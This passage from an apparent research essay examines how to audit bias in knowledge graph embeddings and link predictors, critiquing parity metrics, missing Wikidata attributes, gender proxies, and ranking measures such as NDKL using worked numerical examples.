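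| Combining the values | Plain average, weighted average, highest score | 3 |

This gives 1,296 rankings, but only the first four settings require a new classifier, so the auditor would train 72. The rest is arithmetic on the predictions. The analysis would have five steps:

1. Publish the options before computing any scores, and include every relation that has enough people.
2. Train each classifier several times with different random seeds. *Same Model, Different People* cites research by Ganesh and colleagues that found large differences in fairness metrics between training runs.
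3. Compute every ranking, both with and without the correction for chance.
4. For each relation, report the highest, lowest and median rank, and how often it comes in the top three.
5. Change one setting at a time while holding the others fixed, and count how often a different relation comes first.

The fifth step shows which setting matters most. Researchers often estimate this by fitting a second model that predicts the score from the settings, but *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the estimates may be wrong if that model fits poorly. If the auditor has run every combination of settings, counting the changes directly avoids this problem.

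Auditors should also look at pairs of settings. In Simson and colleagues' analysis of model design, how they split the data for training and testing explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness on its own, and its interaction with the classification cut-off explained another 31.3%. An auditor who varied only the cut-off would have missed most of its influence. They also found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions, which would help an auditor who wanted to add more settings. One setting worth adding is when to stop training, which Sasaki found often affected fairness metrics more in knowledge graphs than in other datasets.

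People would still choose which options to include, and counting the rankings treats every option as equally sensible. If nationality came first in 1,200 of the 1,296 rankings, readers could accept the result without agreeing on the best settings. But if it came first only when the auditor used the highest score instead of an average, the auditor would have to explain why the worst-treated group should decide the ranking.

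## What an automatic screen wrongly flags and what it misses

A ranking can stay the same whatever settings are used and still mislead, because the top relation may be harmless and a harmful one may be missing from the graph. Keidar and colleagues' screen of Wikidata5m had both problems. The position a person plays on a team scored highest with every embedding model, and gender couldn't be ranked because the dataset doesn't contain it.

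### Why team position came top

Keidar and colleagues scored six common relations with profession as the target. For each relation, the table gives the range of demographic parity distance across the four embedding models and the predictive parity distance with each model.

| Relation | Demographic parity distance | Predictive parity: TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
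| position played on team | 1.11–1.26 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| sport | 0.64–0.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| given name | 0.51–0.63 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| country of citizenship | 0.52–0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| languages spoken | 0.46–0.57 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| place of birth | 0.47–0.52 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Half of each distance is the share of a group's predictions that would have to change to match everyone else's. That share averages 56% to 63% for team position and 26% to 32% for given name. These figures are valid as measurements, since anyone who plays in goal is very likely to be an athlete.

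Keidar and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might leave both sports relations alone, because they are related to a person's profession, and debias only given name, because a name "should normally not affect their occupation". Both reasons are sensible, but neither comes from the scores. Team position scores about twice as high as given name, so an auditor who went by scores alone would debias team position first. Being related to profession can't justify leaving a relation alone, because the demographic parity distance measures that for all six relations. Leaving team position alone is justified because people have a team position as a result of being athletes, which the auditor has to know already.

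The same reasoning doesn't settle what to do about citizenship. Its score is within 0.08 of the score for given name with every model, and many people would say that citizenship shouldn't affect a person's occupation either. Others would accept the difference because countries have different economies and popular sports. The score for given name may be partly explained by gender and country too, since someone called Giovanni is probably an Italian man.

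Keidar and colleagues add that both sports relations have a low predictive parity distance, but this is true only of sport, which scores zero throughout. With three of the four models, team position scores higher than given name, the relation they would debias, and its 0.14 is the joint highest distance for those models. All the distances are small in absolute terms. The measure sums the gaps for 11 classes, so 0.14 is an average gap of just over one percentage point per class.

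A low score on this measure can't show that an association is legitimate. If the code follows the printed formula, the measure compares only people with the same recorded profession, so a perfectly accurate classifier would score zero for every relation, including gender, no matter how unequal the record was.

### Subtracting the accepted reasons

An auditor needs a list of acceptable reasons for a difference, and a way to subtract their effect, to separate team position from given name. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) uses the example of a system that sets monthly salaries. Working hours and being a husband or wife are both correlated with gender, but only working hours may be used to explain part of a pay gap between men and women, because hours are a proper basis for pay.

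The survey gives a formula for the explained part of a gap. For each value e of the accepted reason, such as having or not having a degree:

explained gap = Σₑ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(e)

Here P*(e) is the average of two rates: the rate at which the model makes the prediction for men with value e, and the same rate for women with value e. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) calls the rest of the gap the unexplained difference. Suppose a model predicts whether people are physicists, and the auditor accepts a physics degree as a reason.

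| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have a physics degree | 50% | 20% |
| Predicted physicist, among those with the degree | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted physicist, among those without it | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted physicist overall | 30% | 10% |

The total gap is 20 percentage points. The degree explains (0.50 − 0.20) × 0.55 = 16.5 points, which leaves 3.5 unexplained. An auditor who does not accept the degree as a valid reason for the gap would report all 20. Accepting it seems fair if the model is filling in the occupations of people who have already had careers. But if universities turned women away, subtracting those 16.5 points hides the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

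Conditional demographic disparity, the baseline statistic that Wachter and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea within each level of the accepted reason. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) defines the condition for fairness as follows, where G is the group, R the accepted reason, and + and − the favourable and unfavourable predictions:

P(G = unprivileged | ŷ = +, R = r) = P(G = unprivileged | ŷ = −, R = r)

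The physics example has 100 men and 100 women, of whom 70 have the degree. Among those 70, women make up 25% of those predicted to be physicists (10 of 40) and 33% of the rest (10 of 30), so a disparity remains among people with the same qualification. The paper leaves the choice of R to legal or domain experts, or to the courts in each case.

This method would remove the false alarm about team position. If the auditor accepted sport as a reason, they would compare goalkeepers with other footballers, and the gap would nearly vanish because the model would predict "footballer" for almost all of them. But accepting the wrong reason can hide a real bias just as easily. If the auditor accepted given name, almost no unexplained gap would remain between men and women, since nearly everyone called Maria is a woman. A program can do the subtraction, but it can't determine from the correlations alone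 that sport is an acceptable reason and given name is not.

### What a causal model would add

A causal model sets out which facts influence which others, so it can distinguish three cases in which the demographic parity distance could be the same. First, athletes have team positions because of their profession. Second, gender and country influence both the name that parents choose and the child's later career, so names would be associated with professions even if nobody had ever been treated differently because of their name. Third, employers may also discriminate against certain names, in which case the name itself affects a person's career.

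Researchers who study differences in pay and health have methods for separating such cases, but they require strong assumptions. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) divides a racial wage gap into an explained and an unexplained part. The explained part is how much we could expect the gap to shrink if a factor such as education were equalised, provided that no unmeasured influence on both education and wages distorts the comparison. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) also requires positivity, which means that every value of the factor must be possible in the group whose outcomes the researcher wants to predict.

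Knowledge graphs rarely meet these conditions. Wikidata has few facts about people's parents or childhoods, which influence education and career. Positivity fails whenever a group is absent from a role. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) reports that women make up 0.00% of Catholic priests, so an auditor can't use those data to estimate what a model would predict for women who had been ordained.

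A program could at least suggest reasons for a disparity. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) describes a search for subgroups in which some factor affects two groups very differently. The search scores each candidate by the absolute difference between the two estimated effects, and favours a varied set of explanations that each cover enough of the data. An expert would still have to check the causal assumptions and decide whether an explanation justifies the disparity.

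Even after that decision, it may be hard to remove the unfair associations and keep the legitimate ones. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the neurons that lead language models to assume, for example, that a nurse is female. Switching off the 50 most influential ones in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 68% to 47%. It also reduced the probability of the correct answer for words like "sister", which are female by definition, from 91% to 80%. Graph embeddings are much simpler than language models and may behave differently, but anyone who debiases given name should check which correct predictions get worse.

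### Relations that aren't in the data

Wikidata5m lost its gender facts, apparently by accident. Schwertmann and colleagues found only about 4,000 triples with the gender relation in the whole dataset, and these recorded the sex of animals. Only 384 of the 9.8 million facts about people used the relation. They learned from *KEPLER*'s first author, who built Wikidata5m, which tool had matched Wikidata to Wikipedia, and they suspect that this tool dropped the rest because the Wikidata entries for male and female both linked to the same Wikipedia page about gender.

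Keidar and colleagues include no row for gender in their Wikidata5m results and don't comment on its absence. Both automatic screens and audits that start from a list should report what they couldn't score.

Wikidata has many other sensitive relations, but they cover few people. Radstok and colleagues counted how many of the 9.0 million people in a March 2021 copy had at least one value for a given relation. Kronk did the same for 6.5 million people in August 2026.

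| Relation | People with a recorded value, 2021 | People with a recorded value, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 78% | 80% |
| Occupation | 70% | – |
| Given name | 62% | – |
| Citizenship | – | 38% |
| Place of birth | – | 36% |
| Languages | under 17% | – |
| Religion | under 3% | – |
| Ethnic group | – | 1.2% |
| Sexual orientation | – | 0.23% |

The two columns are hard to compare. Kronk's download held 2.5 million fewer people than Wikidata had five years earlier, so it can't be complete. It may not be typical either, since 28.7% of the people with a stated gender were women, while Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, found 22% in a resource built from November 2025 copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia. The very low figures for ethnic group and sexual orientation are still credible, because both relations were also rare in Schwertmann and colleagues' data.

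Missing values can make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that 40% of the people in a graph are Catholic, that a model's predictions differ between Catholics and non-Catholics, and that the graph records religion for a random 3% of people. If the auditor compares the recorded Catholics with everyone else, 39% of that second group will be Catholics with no recorded religion, and the measured gap will be only about 61% of the real one. Dropping everyone without a recorded religion would avoid this but would discard 97% of the people.

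Even that works only if the gaps are random, and for some traits they probably aren't. Kronk tested whether missing values could be explained by other recorded facts, such as gender, citizenship and the number of Wikipedia pages about a person. Those facts seemed to explain the missing values for gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation. For ethnic group and sexual orientation, whether a value is missing seems to depend on the value itself, although Kronk notes that the tests can't prove this.

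Of the 15,240 people whose sexual orientation is recorded in Wikidata, 75.5% are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the Ipsos surveys that Kronk used as a baseline. Editors presumably seldom think to record that someone is straight. A screen that compared gay and straight people in Wikidata would therefore cover only people whose orientation an editor thought worth recording, and its score might not apply to anyone else.

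Some people are missing from the graph altogether. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have an article than white men of similar notability. Wikidata5m includes only entities with a Wikipedia page, so it omits anyone without an article.

Other entities are present but have thin entries. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) measured how richly Wikidata describes an entity on six scales, including how specific its facts are, how well editors have sourced them and how many other entities link to it. They kept the scales separate so that editors could see what an entry needed. Among the oil paintings they examined, 48% of the Brazilian ones had stub entries, compared with none of the French ones. The gap between male and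 female writers differed between the United Kingdom and Nigeria, which a comparison by gender alone would hide. They caution that such gaps may reflect the available sources as well as editors' choices.

Keidar and colleagues' screen would miss a difference in how many triples the graph holds per person in each group. It compares the professions that a classifier predicts, so two groups could score zero even if one had 20 triples per person and the other had three.

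### Gender without the gender relation

Wikidata5m has no gender relation, but its embeddings can still contain information about gender. A program can learn a person's gender from proxy relations such as given name, and from the sports teams, awards and spouses that the person's entry links to.

In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) trained TransH and TransD, two relatives of TransE, on about 200,000 DBpedia triples about people from the United States. They then trained a small neural network to predict each person's gender from the embedding, and it was right 67% to 68% of the time. They report that the embeddings still captured gender after they removed the gender relations from the graph, and conclude that deleting a sensitive relation isn't enough.

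That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the embeddings trained without gender relations, so readers can't tell how much the deletion helped. It also treats 50% as the accuracy of random guessing, which is a useful baseline only if the test included equal numbers of men and women. If 70% of the people in the test were male, a program could reach 70% accuracy by always answering "male".

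Their remedy was to filter the embeddings. They trained one network to predict gender from the filtered embeddings and another to alter each embedding as little as possible while preventing that prediction. Accuracy on gender fell to between 44% and 54%. Accuracy on occupation stayed at 48% to 49% with TransH but fell from 49% to between 41% and 44% with TransD, so removing gender from the TransD embeddings also removed some information about occupation.

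*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) found that an embedding model's outputs can reveal a person's gender with accuracy well above chance, even when it isn't stored. Deleting the gender facts from a graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph is free of gender bias or that it protects people's privacy.

Arduini and colleagues also found that gender was easier to predict for people with many links. The embeddings of people with few links may contain less information about their gender, in which case the screen would probably find less bias against them. The model could still serve them poorly, because it would also have less information about their occupations.

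### Bias along several links

Models can also connect a sensitive trait to a prediction through a chain of triples. Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs*, call this multi-hop relational bias. They define a biased path as one that runs from a sensitive entity, such as male, through one or more other entities to a non-sensitive one, such as engineer. If five of a graph's eight engineers are men, a two-step path from engineer leads to male with probability 0.625 and to female with 0.375.

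Chuang and colleagues argue that earlier debiasing methods deal with only part of the path from an occupation to a sensitive value such as male or female. These methods make a person's gender hard to read from that person's embedding, but the embedding of engineer can remain closer to male than to female. Their method therefore penalises a model during training when an occupation's scores for the paths to two sensitive values differ.

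One test of whether longer paths add bias compared graph neural networks with one, two and three layers. Each layer lets the model use information from one link further away. The two- and three-layer models predicted links better than the single-layer model, but had much worse fairness scores. But on FB15k-237, three of the four reported fairness gaps were smaller with three layers than with two. The results are good evidence that using neighbours of neighbours can add bias, but not that every extra step adds more.

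If the graph has a gender relation, a screen for occupation covers the short path from engineer to male, because it compares the occupations predicted for men and women. Longer paths are harder to screen. In the small graph at the start, Marie Curie is connected to Poland only through Warsaw, but a model could still learn to treat people from Polish towns differently. The screen would score place of birth one town at a time, which hides much of such a difference, as in the earlier example of northern and southern towns.

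An auditor could solve this by adding "country of the place of birth" as a relation and scoring it like any other. But if each of the 225 relations in Schwertmann and colleagues' dataset could be followed by just ten others, there would be 2,250 two-step relations, and the one-in-twenty test would raise about 112 false alarms instead of eleven. Picking only the sensible combinations would reduce the number of false alarms, but the auditor would be choosing relations by hand again.

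### Scoring one relation at a time

When gender is missing from the graph, the screen can at most give high scores to proxies for gender. The high score for the given name relation on Wikidata5m may be an example. The score alone can't show whether names matter because of gender, country or generation. An auditor could find out by comparing people called Maria with other women, but the dataset lacks the gender facts needed to do this.

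The bias is harder to find when it is spread across many weak proxies. Suppose a graph has equal numbers of men and women and no gender relation. Nine other relations each split the people into two equal halves that match gender for 70% of people. If the nine are otherwise unrelated, a classifier that follows the majority of them will identify gender correctly for 90% of people. It could then predict "actor" for everyone it classes as a woman and "politician" for everyone else.

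| | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|
| Gender, if the graph recorded it | 1.60 |
| Each of the nine proxy relations | 0.87 |

The screen would list nine relations with the same score, just over half of what gender would have scored. Debiasing one of them would achieve very little, because the other eight would still predict gender correctly for 87% of people.

A relation can even score zero while strongly affecting the predictions, as gender and religion did in the earlier example of Catholic men and women. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) calls this masked disparity. It measures the visible disparity as I(Z; Ŷ), the information in bits that the prediction Ŷ gives about the group Z. The total disparity is I(Z; (Ŷ, U)), the information about Z that the prediction and the other causal factors, U, give together. The masked disparity is the total minus the visible disparity.

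The paper also distinguishes exempt disparity, which comes from accepted reasons, from the rest. In one of its examples, the total disparity is 1 bit, and all of it is exempt even though only half is visible. Disparity therefore isn't always unfair, whether hidden or visible. To use this measure on a graph, an auditor would need a list of accepted reasons and a causal model to identify U.

An auditor who already suspects a trait of causing bias can test it more directly by taking a sample of people from the graph, getting the missing fact from another source, and comparing the model's predictions for the groups. Schwertmann and colleagues showed that this is practical for gender when they added the missing facts from Wikidata itself. It would be much harder for sexual orientation, which is rarely public, and Kronk warns that auditors can't study it fully without violating people's privacy.

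## How the choice of metric changes the conclusion

Suppose a model predicts occupations for 800 men and 200 women, and an auditor checks how well it identifies lawyers. Of the men, 80 are lawyers, and the model labels 80 men as lawyers, 60 of them correctly. Of the women, 12 are lawyers, and the model labels 12 women as lawyers, 9 of them correctly.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80/800 = 10% | 12/200 = 6% | 0.04 |
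| Precision | 60/80 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% | 0 |
| Recall | 60/80 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 20/720 = 2.8% | 3/188 = 1.6% | 0.01 |
| Share of predicted lawyers | 80/92 = 87% | 12/92 = 13% | 0.74 |

An auditor would report no bias after comparing precision or recall, but might report severe bias after comparing shares. The gap in selection rates is small and matches the data, in which 10% of the men and 6% of the women are recorded as lawyers. The gap in shares is large mainly because the data include four times as many men as women.

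Now suppose the model names only six women as lawyers, all correctly. Its precision is 100% for women and 75% for men, so its answers about women are more reliable. But its recall is 50% for women and 75% for men, so a list of lawyers built from its answers would leave out half of the women and only a quarter of the men. Both figures are correct, but an audit would conclude that the model favours women if it used precision and men if it used recall.

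### Which conditions can hold together

Part of this conflict is arithmetic. Call the proportion of a group who really have an occupation, according to the record, the group's base rate. Then:

selection rate = base rate × recall / precision

For the women in the second example, this gives 0.06 × 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.03, or six women out of 200. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their selection rates must differ. A model with any true positives can therefore satisfy demographic parity, predictive parity and equality of opportunity all at once only if the base rates are equal.

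The best-known impossibility results concern other combinations. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, because the rates are linked:

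false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. When base rates differ, groups with equal precision generally cannot have both equal recall and equal false positive rates.

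The exception is when precision is 100% in both groups, which makes the middle term and both false positive rates zero. A model that named 40 of the 80 male lawyers and 6 of the 12 female lawyers, and nobody else, would miss half of the lawyers in each group but have equal precision, recall and false positive rates despite the different base rates.

Schwertmann and colleagues cite Chouldechova as proof that predictive parity and equality of opportunity can't both hold in any non-trivial case. This claim is too strong, since the first example satisfies both. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms that the two are compatible when base rates differ, but only if the false positive rates also differ. In the first example, the false positive rates are 2.8% and 1.6%, a difference many auditors would accept.

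Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the men to whom the model gives a probability of 30%, 30% really are lawyers, and the same goes for women and for every other probability.
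- Balance for the positive class: male and female lawyers receive the same average probability.
- Balance for the negative class: men and women who aren't lawyers receive the same average probability.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. In the first example, calibration means that the men's probabilities must add up to 80, the number of male lawyers. If lawyers of both sexes receive 0.75 on average, the male lawyers account for 60, which leaves 20 for the other 720 men, or 0.028 each. The women's probabilities must add up to 12. The female lawyers account for 9, which leaves 3 for the other 188 women, or 0.016 each. Men who aren't lawyers therefore get higher probabilities on average than women who aren't. These averages match only if the base rates are equal or every lawyer gets a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for the others.

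Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold together, even approximately, only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to probabilities from any source, including a human expert.

Keidar and colleagues mention these results when they explain why they compute several measures. In practice, the theorems constrain graph audits less than the simpler identity for selection rates does, because neither of the two main audits reports false positive rates, and the score from a model such as TransE is a distance, which an auditor would have to convert into a probability before checking its calibration.

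### A third measure, and a different winner

Keidar and colleagues screened FB15k-237 and found that nationality scored highest on both parity distances in all four embeddings. They also computed translational likelihood, which measures how a profession's score changes when a person's embedding moves slightly towards one group.

| Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
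| gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

Under translational likelihood, gender ranks first in TransE and DistMult, and languages rank first in ComplEx and RotatE. Nationality ranks last in three of the four models. According to the caption of the published table, nationality has the highest scores in all embeddings, but this is true only of the parity distances. In the main text, Keidar and colleagues correctly describe the translational likelihood results as mixed.

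The measures can disagree because the parity distances compare different people, whose professions may differ for many reasons, while translational likelihood holds the person constant. An auditor deciding what to debias could reasonably choose nationality using one measure or gender using the other.

Some of the leads are too small to mean much. In ComplEx, languages leads nationality by 0.293 to 0.289, and Keidar and colleagues give no margins of error. Gender's lead in TransE and DistMult is much clearer, as is its last place in ComplEx.

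### Why the sizes can't be compared across models

Gender's score in TransE is more than 150 times its score in RotatE, but this doesn't mean that TransE is 150 times more biased. Scores for individual professions differ by a similar factor. For example, cinematographer leans male by 0.0367 in TransE and by 0.0002 in RotatE.

Each model has its own score function and scale. In DistMult, for example, doubling every number in every embedding multiplies all the scores by eight, because each score is a sum of products of three numbers. The model ranks every candidate as before, so its predictions don't change. But translational likelihood, computed the same way, becomes 16 times as large, because the nudge is four times as long and each unit of nudge changes the score four times as much.

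The length of the nudge can also vary between relations in the same model. An unadjusted gradient step moves a person's embedding further when the model separates the two values more sharply, so a relation could rank first partly because its nudge was longer. An auditor could avoid both problems by making every nudge the same fraction of the length of the person's embedding and dividing the change in score by the spread of that model's scores across professions.

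In the appendix, Keidar and colleagues' ComplEx scores show no profession leaning towards the United States when they compare it with England. Even production sound mixer, the most American profession, scores −0.0012, while architect leans towards England by 0.0047. Similarly, no profession leans towards English when they compare it with Hindi. One nudge seems to have raised the scores of all professions and the opposite nudge to have lowered them. A change that is the same for every profession does not affect which one the model ranks first, but it does add to the total if the auditor sums absolute changes.

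Keidar and colleagues don't give a formula for combining professions, but they probably added the scores, since the total for gender in TransE is 1.566 and no single profession scores above 0.037. The shift shared across professions may therefore explain much of the gap between gender and the higher-scoring languages and nationality in ComplEx. Subtracting the average change across all professions before adding would show how much of that gap remains.

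The direction of a result may be more reliable than its size. For example, mathematician is among the professions that lean most towards England in all four models, but its score ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0160.

### Five models and three metrics

Schwertmann and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any link predictor, including models that have no embedding of a person to adjust, so they used each model's top-ranked answer. Their test set had 3,763 occupation facts. They knew the person's gender for 1,020 of these, and 85% of those 1,020 facts concern men.

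They compared TransE, DistMult and RotatE with two versions of their text-based model, SimKGC, which learn from different sets of false triples. SimKGC builds on the language model BERT. It was far more accurate than the other three models, ranking the correct tail first about 60% of the time across all relations, compared with 22% to 32%. The table shows the averages over eight occupations and "other".

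| Model | Share of those predicted, men / women | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 76% / 24% | 4.3% / 4.2% | 9% / 5% |
| DistMult | 74% / 26% | 4.3% / 4.7% | 10.9% / 10.8% |
| RotatE | 66% / 34% | 4.1% / 4.4% | 8% / 5% |
| SimKGC, basic version | 79% / 21% | 49% / 45% | 32% / 41% |
| SimKGC, extended version | 77% / 23% | 51% / 49% | 31% / 43% |

Both text-based models have higher precision for men but higher recall for women. Schwertmann and colleagues find the recall result surprising because the models had much less data about women. They conclude that the text-based models are more biased overall because their gaps are generally larger.

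That conclusion depends on comparing groups by differences rather than ratios. The extended SimKGC has a recall of 43% for women and 31% for men, a gap of 12 percentage points. TransE has a recall of 5% for women and 9% for men, a gap of about 4 points. But TransE's recall for women is little more than half its recall for men, while SimKGC's recall for men is nearly three-quarters of its recall for women. An auditor who compared ratios would therefore call TransE more biased on recall, with the bias against women.

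The averages also give great weight to a few people, because every occupation counts equally. The test data have only one woman footballer, so whether a model predicts her occupation correctly changes women's average recall by 11 points, almost as much as the 12-point gap. The test data have no women screenwriters, so recall is undefined for them. Software commonly counts undefined recall as zero. If it did so here, women's recall in the other eight occupations was even higher than the table suggests.

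Screenwriters may also explain the higher precision for men. The extended SimKGC labelled some women as screenwriters, and these predictions were all wrong by definition, so women's precision in that class was zero. This lowers their average over the nine classes. If the model was right about at least roughly one in five of the men it labelled as screenwriters, its precision averaged over the other eight classes was higher for women.

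Gaps in opposite directions may also have cancelled out. Schwertmann and colleagues define a model's overall gap as the average of the absolute gaps in the nine classes. However, their published precision and recall gaps all match the difference between the men's average and the women's average, apart from rounding. DistMult's recall gap is 0.001. If this were an average of nine absolute gaps, recall for men and women would have to differ by less than one percentage point in every class, which is very unlikely with groups this small. DistMult may well favour men in some occupations and women in others.

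### Shares in place of selection rates

The first column of results holds the shares that Schwertmann and colleagues label as selection rates. Their detailed figures for the extended SimKGC confirm that this label is wrong. The shares for women add up to 207% across the nine classes, including 42% for novelist, 40% for poet and 33% for actor. True selection rates would add up to 100%, because the model makes one prediction for each fact.

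In the data, the gap in shares is about 0.7 overall, or 0.67 when averaged over the nine classes, as the models' gaps are. All five models have smaller gaps, from 0.32 to 0.57, so they predicted a higher share of women than the data contain. The basic SimKGC has the largest gap of the five, which makes it the most biased on this measure, but it could just as well be called the most faithful to the data because its gap is closest to the one in the data.

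The same test data give a very different picture when the printed formula for selection rates replaces shares. These are the figures for a model that predicted every occupation correctly:

| Occupation | Share of those predicted, men / women | Selection rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 92% / 8% | 8.3% / 4.0% |
| Actor | 72% / 28% | 3.9% / 8.7% |
| Novelist | 58% / 42% | 2.2% / 9.4% |
| Average gap over all nine classes | 0.67 | 0.04 |

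Most of the novelists are men, but women in the test data are more than four times as likely as men to be novelists. An auditor who looked only at shares would conclude that the prediction favoured men in all three occupations.

Shares are still useful for comparing a model's predictions with the data. The extended SimKGC predicted a higher share of women than the data contain in seven of the nine classes. For instance, women made up 40% of its predicted poets and 25% of the poets in the data. Schwertmann and colleagues put the average excess at 8 percentage points, but they compare an average over the nine classes with women's share of all the facts. Averaging both over the classes gives about 6 points.

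### The order of a list

Precision, recall and selection rates don't depend on the order of results. If a search for lawyers returns ten men followed by ten women, its selection rates are the same as if men and women alternated, although many people look only at the first few results. Auditors who use only a model's top-ranked answer have the same problem, because they count a lawyer for whom the model ranked "lawyer" second the same as one for whom it ranked "lawyer" fiftieth.

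Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) make this criticism of demographic parity in link prediction, and another about subgroups, in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*. They studied networks that link people to people, where audits usually compare links within a group, such as man–man and woman–woman, with links between groups. Suppose there are 50 possible links between men, 50 between women and 100 between a man and a woman. If a model recommends 30 man–man links, no woman–woman links and 30 mixed links, its selection rate is 30% both within and between groups. It satisfies demographic parity even though it never recommends one woman to another.

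This problem would arise in a knowledge graph for relations between two people, such as doctoral student, but not for occupation, because an occupation has no gender. The criticism about order applies to any service that shows a ranked list.

Mattos and colleagues propose a measure from research on search rankings, called NDKL. It checks the mix of groups after the first place, after the first two, and so on down the list:

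NDKL = (1/Z) × Σₖ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

Here π is the target mix and π̂ₖ is the mix in the first k places. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same and grows as they become more different. Dividing by log₂(k + 1) gives the top places more weight, and Z is the sum of the weights.

For example, a list might contain two men and two women, with a target of half and half. The weights for the four places are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, which add up to 2.56. If both men come first, the divergence (with base-2 logarithms) is 1 after the first place, 1 after the second, 0.08 after the third and 0 after the fourth. NDKL is therefore (1 + 0.63 + 0.04 + 0) / 2.56 = 0.65.

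| Order | NDKL | Men's share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| man, woman, man, woman | 0.41 | 59% |
| man, man, woman, woman | 0.65 | 64% |
| woman, woman, man, man | 0.65 | 36% |

Selection rates would be identical for all three lists, so NDKL captures a difference that they miss. But it gives the same score whether men or women come first, so the auditor has to look at the list to find out who benefits. It also can't reach zero in practice, because first place holds only one person and can't be split evenly between men and women. Even the alternating list scores 0.41, although Mattos and colleagues state a lower bound of zero.

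The unavoidable part of the score shrinks as lists get longer, so scores for lists of different lengths are hard to compare. For example, MORAL, the method Mattos and colleagues propose, scored 0.22 for the top 100 links on a Facebook network and 0.04 for the top 1,000. MORAL trains a separate model for each type of link, then fills the ranking one place at a time, choosing the type that keeps the mix closest to the target.

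On a credit network with age as the sensitive attribute, GraphAIR, a method for training fairer graph models, scored 0.00 on demographic parity but 0.67 on NDKL, while MORAL scored 0.01 on NDKL. An auditor who used only demographic parity would have found no problem with GraphAIR.

### Repeating the experiment

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the work and confirmed its main claims, but first had to correct the code. The published code computed the target mix from people's labels instead of link types, and demographic parity from the group of only one person in each link. The code for NDKL was missing.

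The corrections reduced MORAL's advantage. DetConstSort, a competing method that reorders rankings, had originally found almost no true links on the Facebook network (precision 0.00), but in the new tests its precision was 0.97, the same as MORAL's. Across the six networks, MORAL's NDKL was between 0.00 and 0.01, and the three competing methods scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Oldenburg and colleagues didn't rerun GraphAIR, so the contrast between 0.00 and 0.67 still depends on the original code.

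Their evidence that demographic parity misses bias is also weaker than it looks. They compare the average scores of within-group and between-group links among the top 1,000. These links all have high scores, so the averages will tend to be close even if one type of link is rare. Comparing how often each type reaches the top 1,000 would show that rarity, but it would still miss differences in how the links are ranked within the top 1,000 and differences between the two types of within-group link.

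MORAL chooses links by minimising the same divergence that NDKL measures, so a good NDKL score is hardly independent evidence that it works. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, attention-weighted rank fairness, which adds up the weights of the positions each group occupies and compares each group's share of the total with the target. In the list with two men first, men get 64% of the weight and women 36%. Each share differs from the target by about 0.14, and the unrounded differences add up to a score of 0.27. This measure is easier to interpret than NDKL because the shares show which group benefits.

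MORAL did well on the second measure too, but the two measures ranked other methods differently. On one sample of the Slovak social network Pokec, DetConstSort scored slightly better than FairWalk on NDKL (0.02 against 0.03) but about twice as badly on the attention measure (0.12 against 0.06). Even auditors who agree that order matters can therefore reach different rankings if they choose different measures.

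Both measures depend on the target. Mattos and colleagues use the mix in the existing graph. Oldenburg and colleagues caution that a low score then shows only that a ranking preserves that mix. If 85% of the people in a graph are men, a ranking with 85% men throughout would score almost perfectly. An auditor who thinks the graph is skewed has to choose another target, such as equal numbers or the mix in the profession today.

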